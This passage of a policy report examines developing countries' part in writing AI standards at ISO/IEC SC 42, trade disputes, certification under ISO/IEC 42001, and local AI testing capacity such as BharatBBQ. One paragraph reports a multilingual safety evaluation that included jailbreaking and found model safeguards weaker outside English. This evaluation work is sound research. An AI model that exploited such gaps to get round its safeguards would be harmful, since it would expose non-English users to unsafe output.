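The WTO says the committee discussed 201 trade concerns between mid-October 2024 and mid-October 2025, and that members often resolve such concerns without a legal dispute. It classed 11 of them as persistent. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed 79 concerns and reported progress on three older ones. Raising a concern is probably the most useful part of the agreement for a small exporter, since it costs far less than a lawsuit and can be done while the rule is still a draft.

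### What happens when talks fail

Binding rulings are now hard to get because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The United States has blocked the appointment of its judges. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and it failed when the United States again refused to support it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

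Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the panel's ruling without binding force. If Indonesia brought its clove cigarette case today, the United States could in principle leave it unresolved by appealing. Some members have joined an interim arrangement that handles appeals through arbitration. The EU and China both belong, so they could get a final ruling in a dispute over the AI Act. The arrangement covers a dispute only when both sides have joined, and the United States has not.

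Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, and on the day of Colombia's proposal they held a separate session on developing countries' access to dispute settlement. That access depends on money as well as working courts. A case over AI microscopes would need trade lawyers and engineers who could explain the software, and it might take several years. The firm in Nairobi might have sold only a few dozen microscopes to the country concerned. Kenya might reasonably decide that those sales don't justify the cost of a case, and help the firm pay for its certificate instead.

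## Who writes the AI standards

SC 42 is open to every country's standards body, in line with trade law, and bodies from developing countries make up at least a third of its members. But most of the people who lead its groups and edit its drafts come from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea, and most of the others come from China and India. India's experience is probably the most useful to other developing countries. One Indian proposal developed into an ISO/IEC document on testing AI, but nearly half of India's registrations in SC 42's groups had become inactive.

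### How a draft becomes a standard

A national standards body joins SC 42 as a participating or an observing member. Participating members must vote on drafts and are supposed to contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment, but they have no vote on whether to start a project. National bodies also nominate experts to the working groups that write the text. Each project's editor keeps the draft and proposes an answer to every comment, and so usually has more influence over the wording than anyone else.

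The voting rules below come from the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rulebook. The times come mostly from recent projects in *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

| Stage | Time | What happens | What a country needs to have influence |
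|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must offer an expert | An outline and someone willing to edit it |
| Working draft | Often a year or more | Experts write the text in a working group | Specialists who attend regularly |
| Committee draft | 10 weeks for one recent draft | National bodies comment, and the group answers each comment | Staff who can suggest replacement wording |
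| Enquiry draft | 12-week ballot | Every national body may vote, including those outside SC 42 | An agreed national position with technical reasons |
| Final draft | 8-week ballot, which ISO can skip | Members accept or reject the text | Little, because only editorial changes remain |

Participants have the most influence over a standard at the start, when they agree on an outline of what it will cover. By the committee draft stage, a newcomer has to persuade the group to reopen text it has already argued over. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001 a year later. ISO published the standard in December 2023, so a country that joined that year would have been too late to change much except the wording.

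Some of the influence comes even earlier, from having a working practice that can become a standard. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) describes a February 2026 panel in Delhi where the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said developers' best practices should now "graduate into actual formal standards". Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Qualcomm also had speakers on the panel. The Google DeepMind speaker said the company had not invested heavily in standards before but now gave them the highest priority. Poorer countries will therefore face more competition for influence than they would have a few years ago.

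Following a project from start to finish takes a lot of an expert's time. SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year, each about a week long, and often allows 36 months for a project. Suppose an expert attends all six plenaries in that period and spends two more days a month on drafts and calls. That makes 102 working days, or nearly five months of full-time work. If each trip cost $3,000, travel would add $18,000. Attending online would save the travel money, but somebody would still have to pay for the expert's time.

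Developing countries have more power to stop a draft than to write one. An enquiry draft fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If only the 75 members of SC 42 voted, and all of them did, 19 negative votes would block a draft, and at least 25 of the members are from developing countries. However, they would have to agree with one another, and ISO doesn't count negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

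### Who belongs to SC 42

In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members, according to an archived ISO page. By September 2025, it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, a 60 percent increase in total membership. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) puts the share of developing countries at more than 33 percent, but does not break down membership by region or income, or give the number of developing countries that are only observers. The committee has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend a typical plenary.

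It is easier to tell where the people who hold SC 42's posts come from. The table combines the list of officers in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a page published by SC 42's parent committee, with the project editors whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2024. It counts posts, so the few people who hold two are counted twice.

| Where the post-holder comes from | Officers (17) | Project editors (27) |
|---|---|---|
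| Europe | 7 | 11 |
| United States and Canada | 4 | 4 |
| Japan and South Korea | 3 | 7 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 0 | 0 |

High-income countries held 15 of the 17 officers' posts and 23 of the 27 editors' posts. The only African officer, from South Africa, helped run a joint group on language on behalf of another ISO committee. According to ISO, an American chairs SC 42 and the American standards institute runs its secretariat. The editor of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, came from Germany. An editor from Ethiopia might have noticed sooner that the standard's rule on audit team leaders is hard to meet in a country that has no such leaders.

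The parent committee has a similar mix. For its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating national bodies and one observer, Peru. The participants include Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa, but none of the 26 bodies is from a low-income country.

### What the World Bank's figures measure

In 2024, low-income countries sent an average of about nine delegates each to ISO meetings, while high-income countries sent an average of 525. These World Bank figures cover all of ISO's work, not only AI, and are based on a survey that the bank ran with ISO in 2025.

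| Income group | National bodies in the sample | Committees per body | Share of ISO's active committees | Delegates per body | Delegates per committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 20 | 7% | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lower-middle | 28 | 41 | 15% | 14 | 0.3 |
| Upper-middle | 34 | 125 | 46% | 65 | 0.5 |
| High | 41 | 228 | 84% | 525 | 2.3 |

Each count and its matching percentage imply a total of roughly 270 to 290 committees, so the percentages must be averages too. The 84 percent figure is the share of committees that the average high-income country belongs to, not the share that have a high-income member.

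The last column, calculated from the others, matters most here. High-income countries belong to 11 times as many committees as low-income ones but send 58 times as many delegates. A low-income country with nine delegates and 20 committees must leave at least 11 of them without a delegate. Lower-middle-income countries, which include Kenya and Bangladesh, have even fewer delegates per committee.

These averages may even overstate how much poorer countries participate. According to the World Bank, ISO surveyed 173 national bodies, but the chart covers only 116, and a body with too few staff to answer a survey probably has too few to attend many committees. The figures also aren't specific to AI. Poorer countries may well participate more in SC 42 than in the average committee, because governments care more about AI than about most subjects ISO covers.

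### Members who fall silent

The Bureau of Indian Standards' 2024 *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* gives a rare view of what membership involves from week to week. It has 78 registrations covering about 38 people, since many belong to several groups. The bureau marked 36 of them "no further response", usually after the person had offered to work on a particular document. One of these 36 registrations stayed on the list anyway because the expert was leading a project elsewhere in SC 42.

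The bureau was right to check who still took part, and a similar check in Germany or the United States might also find many silent names. Most of these people have full-time jobs at universities, software companies or public bodies and do the standards work on top, so it would be unfair to call the Indian experts unreliable. But the list shows that counting registered experts can overstate participation. India had far more of them than the average SC 42 member, which has about 11, yet its only registered expert in the group on functional safety, which covers AI in systems whose failure could injure people, was among the silent ones. The bureau noted that it needed to find active experts for that group.

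The list also makes it less clear that a delegation speaks for its country. Several of the active experts worked for the Indian branches of Intel, ABB and Samsung. They may represent Indian conditions well, but their employers also have engineers in other countries' delegations.

A country can also attend without having much influence, as Brazil did at the October 2024 plenary in Versailles. SC 42 considered whether to hold ballots on six new projects, and Brazil abstained on all six. It may have had good reasons, such as wanting to consult at home first, but the other members learned nothing about what it wanted.

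### What India and China have achieved

India was to supply the editor for three of those six projects, and China, Japan and South Korea for one each. The United States objected to all four of the Indian and Chinese proposals and the United Kingdom to three of them, but the committee sent them to ballot anyway. The resolutions don't give the reasons for the objections, which may have been more about overlap or quality than politics. By September 2025, SC 42's new areas of work included descriptions of machine learning models, the subject of China's proposal, and the quality of generative AI's output, the subject of one of India's. India and China, both large developing countries, can evidently put subjects on the agenda over the objections of powerful members.

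India hosted the next plenary, in New Delhi in April 2025. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported that more than 350 experts from 70 countries attended. The committee has 75 members and its meetings usually draw 250 people, half of them online, so the higher figure may include people who came for the workshop held alongside the plenary. Hosting spares local experts the cost of travel and can persuade ministries to take the work seriously. It doesn't give a country more votes, and India's projects were under way before the meeting.

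China has been involved in SC 42 since the committee's first meeting, held in Beijing in 2018. A Chinese expert leads its working group on computing methods, and another edited ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers how people can keep control of automated AI systems, a subject close to the centre of AI safety. The World Bank groups China with the high-income economies in discussing committee membership, so China's success is little evidence of what Kenya or Bangladesh could do.

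China also works outside ISO. In a 2019 progress report on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas investment programme, the Chinese government counted 85 agreements on standards with 49 countries and regions. Such agreements can help a partner country use Chinese standards without waiting for an international committee. They might also win China support at ISO, but the Versailles resolutions, which record seven abstentions on China's proposal, don't show whether any country voted for it because of an agreement. For a firm in Nairobi, the more practical risk is having to meet another set of requirements.

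### Whether a seat has changed a text

The best example is the third part of ISO/IEC 42119, on verifying and validating AI systems. It began as project 17847, which the Indian bureau lists as India's proposal. In April 2022, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on it. An Indian expert became one of its editors, and in 2024 the committee made it part of the new series on testing. At that point, SC 42 expected to publish it in July 2026.

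India also provided the editor of ISO/IEC 24668, a 2022 standard on managing big data analytics. But the testing document matters more for AI safety capacity because it covers checking AI systems themselves.

How India staffed the project may explain part of its success. Seven of India's nine registrations in the testing group belonged to people who had worked on that one proposal, and the other two had become inactive. In the group on AI in health, where India had no proposal of its own, four of its six registrations had become inactive. Experts probably keep participating when they have their own text to defend, though India may also have proposed projects where it already had committed people.

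Drafts are confidential, and in practice so are the comments on them, so nobody outside the committee can say which sentences India got into the document. An African or Latin American delegate may likewise have changed a clause in some AI standard without the public knowing. But none of the project editors whom SC 42 reappointed in 2020 or 2024 came from either region.

### Programmes meant to widen participation

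World Bank economists told CEN-CENELEC that ISO's action plan for developing countries sponsors delegates to attend meetings linked to their national priorities. Mujica and Gill, in *The global economy runs on standards*, explain that an ISO committee called DEVCO draws up and oversees the plan. Neither account reports how many sponsored delegates have gone to SC 42 or whether they continued after the funding ended. SC 42 has grown since 2020, as one would expect if these programmes worked, but the boom in AI would have attracted new members anyway.

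The pandemic came closer to testing the effect of remote participation. SC 42 held all six of its plenaries from April 2020 to October 2022 online, so travel costs kept nobody away from them during most of the work on ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2020, people from developing countries held two of the 11 editors' posts on SC 42's list. Four years later they held four of 27, or eight of 33 counting the editors nominated for the six new projects. In both years, all of these editors came from India and China. Cheaper attendance may have brought more countries into the discussion, but it doesn't seem to have spread the drafting to more developing countries.

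The Seoul Statement of December 2025 promises a more inclusive community and more training, but the text published in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) contains no target, budget or deadline. A specific promise, such as funding 20 experts for three years, would have been easier to check. About 270 people from 49 countries attended the summit. Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) calls the statement an important first step and asks for support so that more kinds of groups can take part.

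The shared AI standards database, which the ITU, ISO, the IEC and partners launched in July 2025, lets people search more than 700 AI standards and reports, including some still in development. An official in Kampala could use it to spot a relevant project early, when it is easiest to influence, but would still need an expert to send.

Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) reports that at the launch, the UN's technology envoy said the usual process for writing standards was "not fit for purpose" for AI because it is too slow. Faster standards would help regulators but could easily narrow participation. A large company can answer a draft in four weeks, but a standards body with one official for all of information technology may need the full ten.

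Regional cooperation looks more promising, and Europe already practises it. Its AI standards committee develops some drafts jointly with SC 42, and each European country also has its own national body. ISO lists 28 outside organisations as SC 42's liaison partners, which can contribute to its work but not vote. Ten of them are European bodies, including the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation, and none is a regional body from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The African Organisation for Standardisation could apply to become a liaison partner, which would cost far less than sending a delegate from every member country.

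Neighbouring countries could also divide the reading. At 102 days of expert time per working group over three years, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi would each need 510 days to follow all five of SC 42's main groups. If each country followed one group and shared its notes, each would need 102 days, and those that had joined as participating members would still vote separately. The five would have to agree often enough to trust one another's advice. Agreement should be easier on connectivity or local languages than on rules that affect their competing firms.

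They would do best to start with a project that has barely begun. In 2025 SC 42 reported a new joint group with ISO's financial services committee, and its new subjects included which standards AI in finance needs. An expert from Nairobi who joined a group like that at the start could explain, before anyone had settled which data a lender should check, how a credit model misses a trader's income when her phone line is in her husband's name.

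## Whether demand for certificates creates AI safety skills in developing countries

The best-documented testing of AI systems in developing countries has come from universities, civil society groups and governments. Optimists expect the market for certificates to train testers too, as foreign buyers ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification and local certifiers and laboratories open to serve the firms that need it. People who work there would then go on to test AI systems for harm, for example by finding out why a credit model misses a trader's income. Some foreign buyers do ask for certification, but local certifiers are short of staff, and auditing a firm teaches little about testing a model.

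Audits also create few jobs. If 50 Kenyan firms were certified and each needed five audit days a year, the total of 250 days would employ little more than one full-time auditor. With supervision, those days could in principle give 25 people the ten days of practice that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, but most of them would then have to audit other standards for a living.

If an analyst at each of the 50 firms also spent 20 days a year testing the firm's models, that would total 1,000 days, enough work for four or five full-time testers. Certification could therefore build more skills through firms' own tests than through the audits, provided that firms include serious tests in their plans.

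### What earlier certificates left behind

The number of accreditors in the IAF's recognition arrangement grew almost fivefold between 1998 and 2017, as ISO 9001 spread. But demand for certificates is only one possible cause, since governments often started building quality infrastructure before there were enough customers to attract private firms.

A country also needs only one accreditor but many auditors, and Ethiopia still has fewer than 100 ISO 9001 auditors. The World Bank reports that only about 6 percent of small and medium-sized food processing firms in East Africa have adopted demanding international standards for safety or quality. Most follow good hygiene and management practices, but the cost of the formal standards deters them.

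Tunisia's car-parts industry, which supplied 14 percent of the country's exports in 2021, is a more encouraging case. COFICAB, which makes cables for Volkswagen, BMW and General Motors, holds certificates for quality, environmental management and worker safety, as well as one for IATF 16949, the car industry's own quality standard. Tunisia's automotive association is helping local companies with environmental goals and working conditions, partly because carmakers keep raising their demands. Mercedes-Benz, for example, plans to work only with carbon-neutral suppliers.

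This is good evidence that customers' demands can change what suppliers do. The evidence that certification creates a local auditing profession is much weaker, because the World Bank's account covers jobs, exports and certificates but not Tunisian auditors, accreditors or laboratories. IATF 16949 may also have done little for Tunisia's accreditor, since the car industry itself approves the certifiers for that standard.

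Carmakers also specify how a cable must perform, so a cable maker needs to test its product whatever certificates it holds. A European bank would create a similar need for testing if it asked the Nairobi lender for test results, but might not if it asked only for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Skills can also leave with the foreign companies that brought them. In Indonesia, multinational companies improved energy efficiency, but the gains reversed after they left because the country lacked the testing capacity and enforcement to sustain them. Across developing countries, local suppliers are more likely to hold quality certificates where foreign companies have started more projects. But in some Latin American countries, foreign affiliates did not significantly affect ISO 9000 adoption, perhaps because many worked in industries such as mining and had weak links with local suppliers. An AI firm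 that licenses its model over the internet could have even weaker links with its foreign customers, who may never send an engineer to its office.

### Who asks for AI assurance

AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system or its maker is trustworthy and telling others the result. It includes audits and tests. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, February 2026), a brief published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners from civil society groups, assurance firms and universities in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

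One interviewee said that the companies carrying out AI assurance in the Global South mostly have international clients, and that rules such as the EU AI Act drive their interest. This supports the optimists' expectation that foreign demand comes first, but it is one person's view, and it also suggests the demand is narrow. Dias thinks voluntary assurance has been slow to grow because developing countries have few AI developers of their own to ask for it.

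Foreign demand may also bypass local certifiers, because an exporter will buy whatever its client or the client's regulator accepts. A supplier preparing for the EU AI Act may spend its money on complying with EN 18286 and hiring a European adviser.

Domestic law could create steadier demand, but most developing countries have no AI law that requires assurance. Brazil's proposed AI law would require risk and impact assessments and let regulators accredit the professionals who carry out assurance. India is at an earlier stage. On 8 October 2026, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

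Governments may also hesitate because they fear foreign retaliation. The EU's rules drew threats of tariffs, and Dias points out that most developing countries would find such pressure harder to withstand, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

### Whether local certifiers can do the work

An interviewee told Dias that many certification bodies in developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI, and that few people there yet understand ISO/IEC 42001 well. This too rests on a single interview, but it is plausible. Someone with enough experience to qualify as an AI auditor could often earn more by building AI, and perhaps more still by emigrating. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* cites an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad.

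Strict requirements for auditors may worsen the shortage. Dias warns that they could drive assurance professionals in poorer countries out of business, because many have had unconventional careers and struggle to obtain internationally recognised credentials. Lower requirements would let more of them qualify, but foreign buyers might then trust their certificates less.

India's accreditation board, NABCB, has a scheme to accredit bodies that certify AI management systems. This gives Indian certifiers a reason to train AI auditors and a way to gain recognition without going to a foreign accreditor. So far, the scheme's only visible product is a checklist for applicants, which does not show that the board has accredited anyone.

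Elsewhere, foreign certifiers are getting at least some of the early work, as BSI did in Saudi Arabia.

Singapore has tried testing AI products as well as accrediting certifiers, though it is too rich to show what poorer countries can do. In 2025 a government agency and the AI Verify Foundation ran a generative AI testing pilot that matched 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine places, including other Southeast Asian countries. In one project Asenion, an assurance company based in Canada and Sweden, worked with the Taiwanese company Mind Interview to adapt international testing standards to hiring in Southeast Asia. The pilot gave testers practice on real products, which accrediting certifiers would not have done.

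### Why auditing and testing need different skills

Dias separates procedural evaluations, which check whether an organisation followed certain steps, from substantive ones, which examine an AI system or its effects. ISO/IEC 42001 audits are procedural. An auditor needs to know the standard and be able to sample records, interview staff and notice when a document contradicts what people do. A tester needs statistics, programming and machine learning, as well as knowledge of the field where people will use the system.

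Suppose the Nairobi lender wants to know whether its model refuses reliable women more often than reliable men. It cannot tell from its ordinary records, because they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. A tester might suggest making small trial loans to everyone who applies in one month, whatever score the model gives them. Say 100 women and 100 men repay, and the model would have approved 82 of those women and 90 of those men.

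The gap is eight percentage points. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the model treated both groups alike, so a good tester would ask for more data before drawing a conclusion. If the approval rates were the same with 1,000 people in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The lender's staff might instead write "no significant difference" in the file and investigate no further. An auditor who found the planned test, its recorded result and a manager's signature could reasonably conclude that the lender had followed its procedure. The auditor might know enough statistics to object, but the rules for auditors do not require that knowledge.

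Even the statistician could miss the cause, because the lender's data would not show the husbands' phone lines. A sociologist who spent a week with market traders might learn about them. Dias includes interviews, surveys and ethnography (close observation of how people live and work) among the methods for studying how AI affects people.

Some auditing skills carry over to AI safety work. An auditor learns to trace a decision through a firm's records and to notice when a test was missed. A programmer who became an auditor would also still know how to program. The weak point in the optimists' argument is the assumption that auditing itself teaches people to test AI systems.

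Dias still recommends that countries with few resources prioritise organisational assurance, which the brief calls "low-hanging fruit", along with important uses of AI such as health care and finance. This is sensible where the alternative is no assurance at all, since a procedural audit needs little computing power. But a country that trained only auditors would have few people able to judge the quality of a test rather than just confirm that it had taken place.

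### What testing costs

Large tests can be expensive. Stanford University's HELM project scored 30 language models on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, across 42 scenarios. The researchers spent $38,001 on access to closed models. Testing open models took an estimated 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models.

According to Dias, renting Google's least powerful GPUs costs about $500 a month, and renting its most powerful option costs about $64,000. At the lower price, 19,500 hours would cost around $13,000, but the total would be higher because weaker chips would take longer. An African university that had to spend over $50,000 on one round of tests would probably have to give up something else.

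These figures, however, come from a 2022–23 paper and cover 30 models. A team in Dhaka checking one Bengali chatbot would need only a small fraction of that computing power, and the Nairobi lender could probably test its credit-scoring model on a laptop. For systems like that, skilled staff and suitable data are likely to be scarcer than chips.

Privacy law can make it expensive to use data for AI safety testing. AICE Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya, tests AI safety with federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on local devices, and with blockchain cryptography. Both methods are costly and difficult. Dias says that removing identifying details could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the price, but that the Kenyan Data Protection Act and other countries' rules requiring data to stay within their borders forced AICE Africa to use these methods.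 A larger budget for certification would not remove this obstacle.

Public budgets for AI safety differ between countries even more than the cost of testing suggests. Dias gives initial allocations for trust and safety of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute, $51 million for the EU's, $65 million for the UK's and $82 million for the US's. The US figure comes from a budget request and those for the other three institutes from an October 2024 paper, so they may not match what the institutes received or spent in 2025.

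The UK's allocation is more than 30 times India's, although India has about 20 times as many people. Because salaries are lower in India, $2 million pays for more staff there than in Britain, but that could offset only part of the gap. The allocations may also cover different kinds of work.

### How researchers adapted a bias test to India

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures whether a language model relies on stereotypes. It might describe two people applying for a flat and ask which is likely to pay the rent late. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the person from one group is probably biased. BBQ covers race, gender, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not caste, a major source of discrimination in India.

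Aditya Tomar, Nihar Ranjan Sahoo and Pushpak Bhattacharyya built an Indian version, BharatBBQ, in 2025. As Dias describes it, the work had five steps:

1. They checked the original question templates by hand, and removed, changed or added templates to suit India.
2. Human annotators judged whether the new templates made sense in an Indian setting.
3. They translated the templates into seven Indian languages.
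4. Human translators checked the automated translations.
5. They developed new ways of scoring the answers, and only then began the experiments, in which another language model acted as judge.

A literal translation of BBQ would have left out caste. Adding caste takes more than putting new group names into old questions, because the stereotypes differ too. For instance, a surname can reveal caste to an Indian reader, which an American researcher might miss.

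Building the benchmark required computer scientists, translators and people who knew Indian society. Someone who spent the same months auditing firms against ISO/IEC 42001 would have learned to ask whether a firm tests for bias, and might have asked about caste, but would not have learned to build the benchmark. Once it exists, an auditor can check that firms use it. A country can therefore benefit from having both kinds of expert, but someone has to pay for the benchmark first.

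### Where testing skills have come from

Kenya has gained experience through an international network of government institutes. In 2025 it joined eight other members, including Japan, Singapore and the UK, in testing how well language models resist harmful requests in ten languages. These included Kiswahili and Telugu, a language of southern India, although India took no part. The tests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get round a model's safeguards. The testers found that safeguards were weaker outside English and that automated translation of the data was not good enough.

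In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the network had ten members, and Kenya was still the only developing country among them. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

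At a meeting in Seoul that month, the network completed its first guide for outside testers, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping records. France's institute also published advice for testers with little time or money. It recommends first identifying the decision that the results will inform, then running light tests to see whether a fuller study is worthwhile. A small team in Nairobi could use this advice without belonging to the network. Kenya's membership gives its officials colleagues to learn from, but it is little evidence of how many people in Kenya can run a test.

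India's position is less settled. Dias counts it among the countries with a safety institute because the government announced one in January 2025. But Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, was still waiting for the institute to be formally created before adding to the existing 13 safety projects. That month, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

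Indian researchers can evidently build AI safety tests, but they have had less success in getting developers to use them. BharatBBQ adapts an American test. The civil society group Tattle Civic Tech started from frameworks by MLCommons and worked with Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and members of affected communities to write about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, complained to Business Standard that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". Taken literally, this seems inconsistent with BharatBBQ's existence. His claim that AI models don't use benchmarks developed independently in India is more convincing.

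A newer platform may help with that. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched it in August 2026 to assess AI systems for Indian conditions. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), it covers safety and legal reasoning as well as languages, accents and dialects. If companies consult its results before buying or releasing a system, testers will have customers even without demand for ISO certificates.

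Foreign governments and charities offer training too. Germany's development agency helped create a method for assessing AI risks and ethics, and piloted it in six settings in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific. AI Safety Asia ran two-day and four-day courses for Indonesian officials. Such training can help officials ask better questions, but four days is too short to teach someone to test AI systems.

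China has promised training on a larger scale. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members included Ethiopia, Indonesia and Pakistan, and President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread evenly over 100 countries, that would be ten places a year for each. Ten well-trained testers a year would make a real difference to a small country, but the pledge is for AI training in general, and people who learn to build AI may go on to build it rather than test it.

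None of these efforts began with demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, partly because the standard is new. Certification could still help keep such work going after a grant ends, because research groups often struggle to find paying clients.

Suppose each of the 50 Kenyan firms listed an outside test of its model as one of its controls and paid a local university group $5,000 a year to run it. The resulting $250,000 would be enough to employ six testers at $40,000 each. The auditor would check every year that the test had taken place, so a firm would find it harder to cancel the test unnoticed. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this but does not require it, so a buyer such as the European bank, or a Kenyan regulator, would have to ask for the test specifically.
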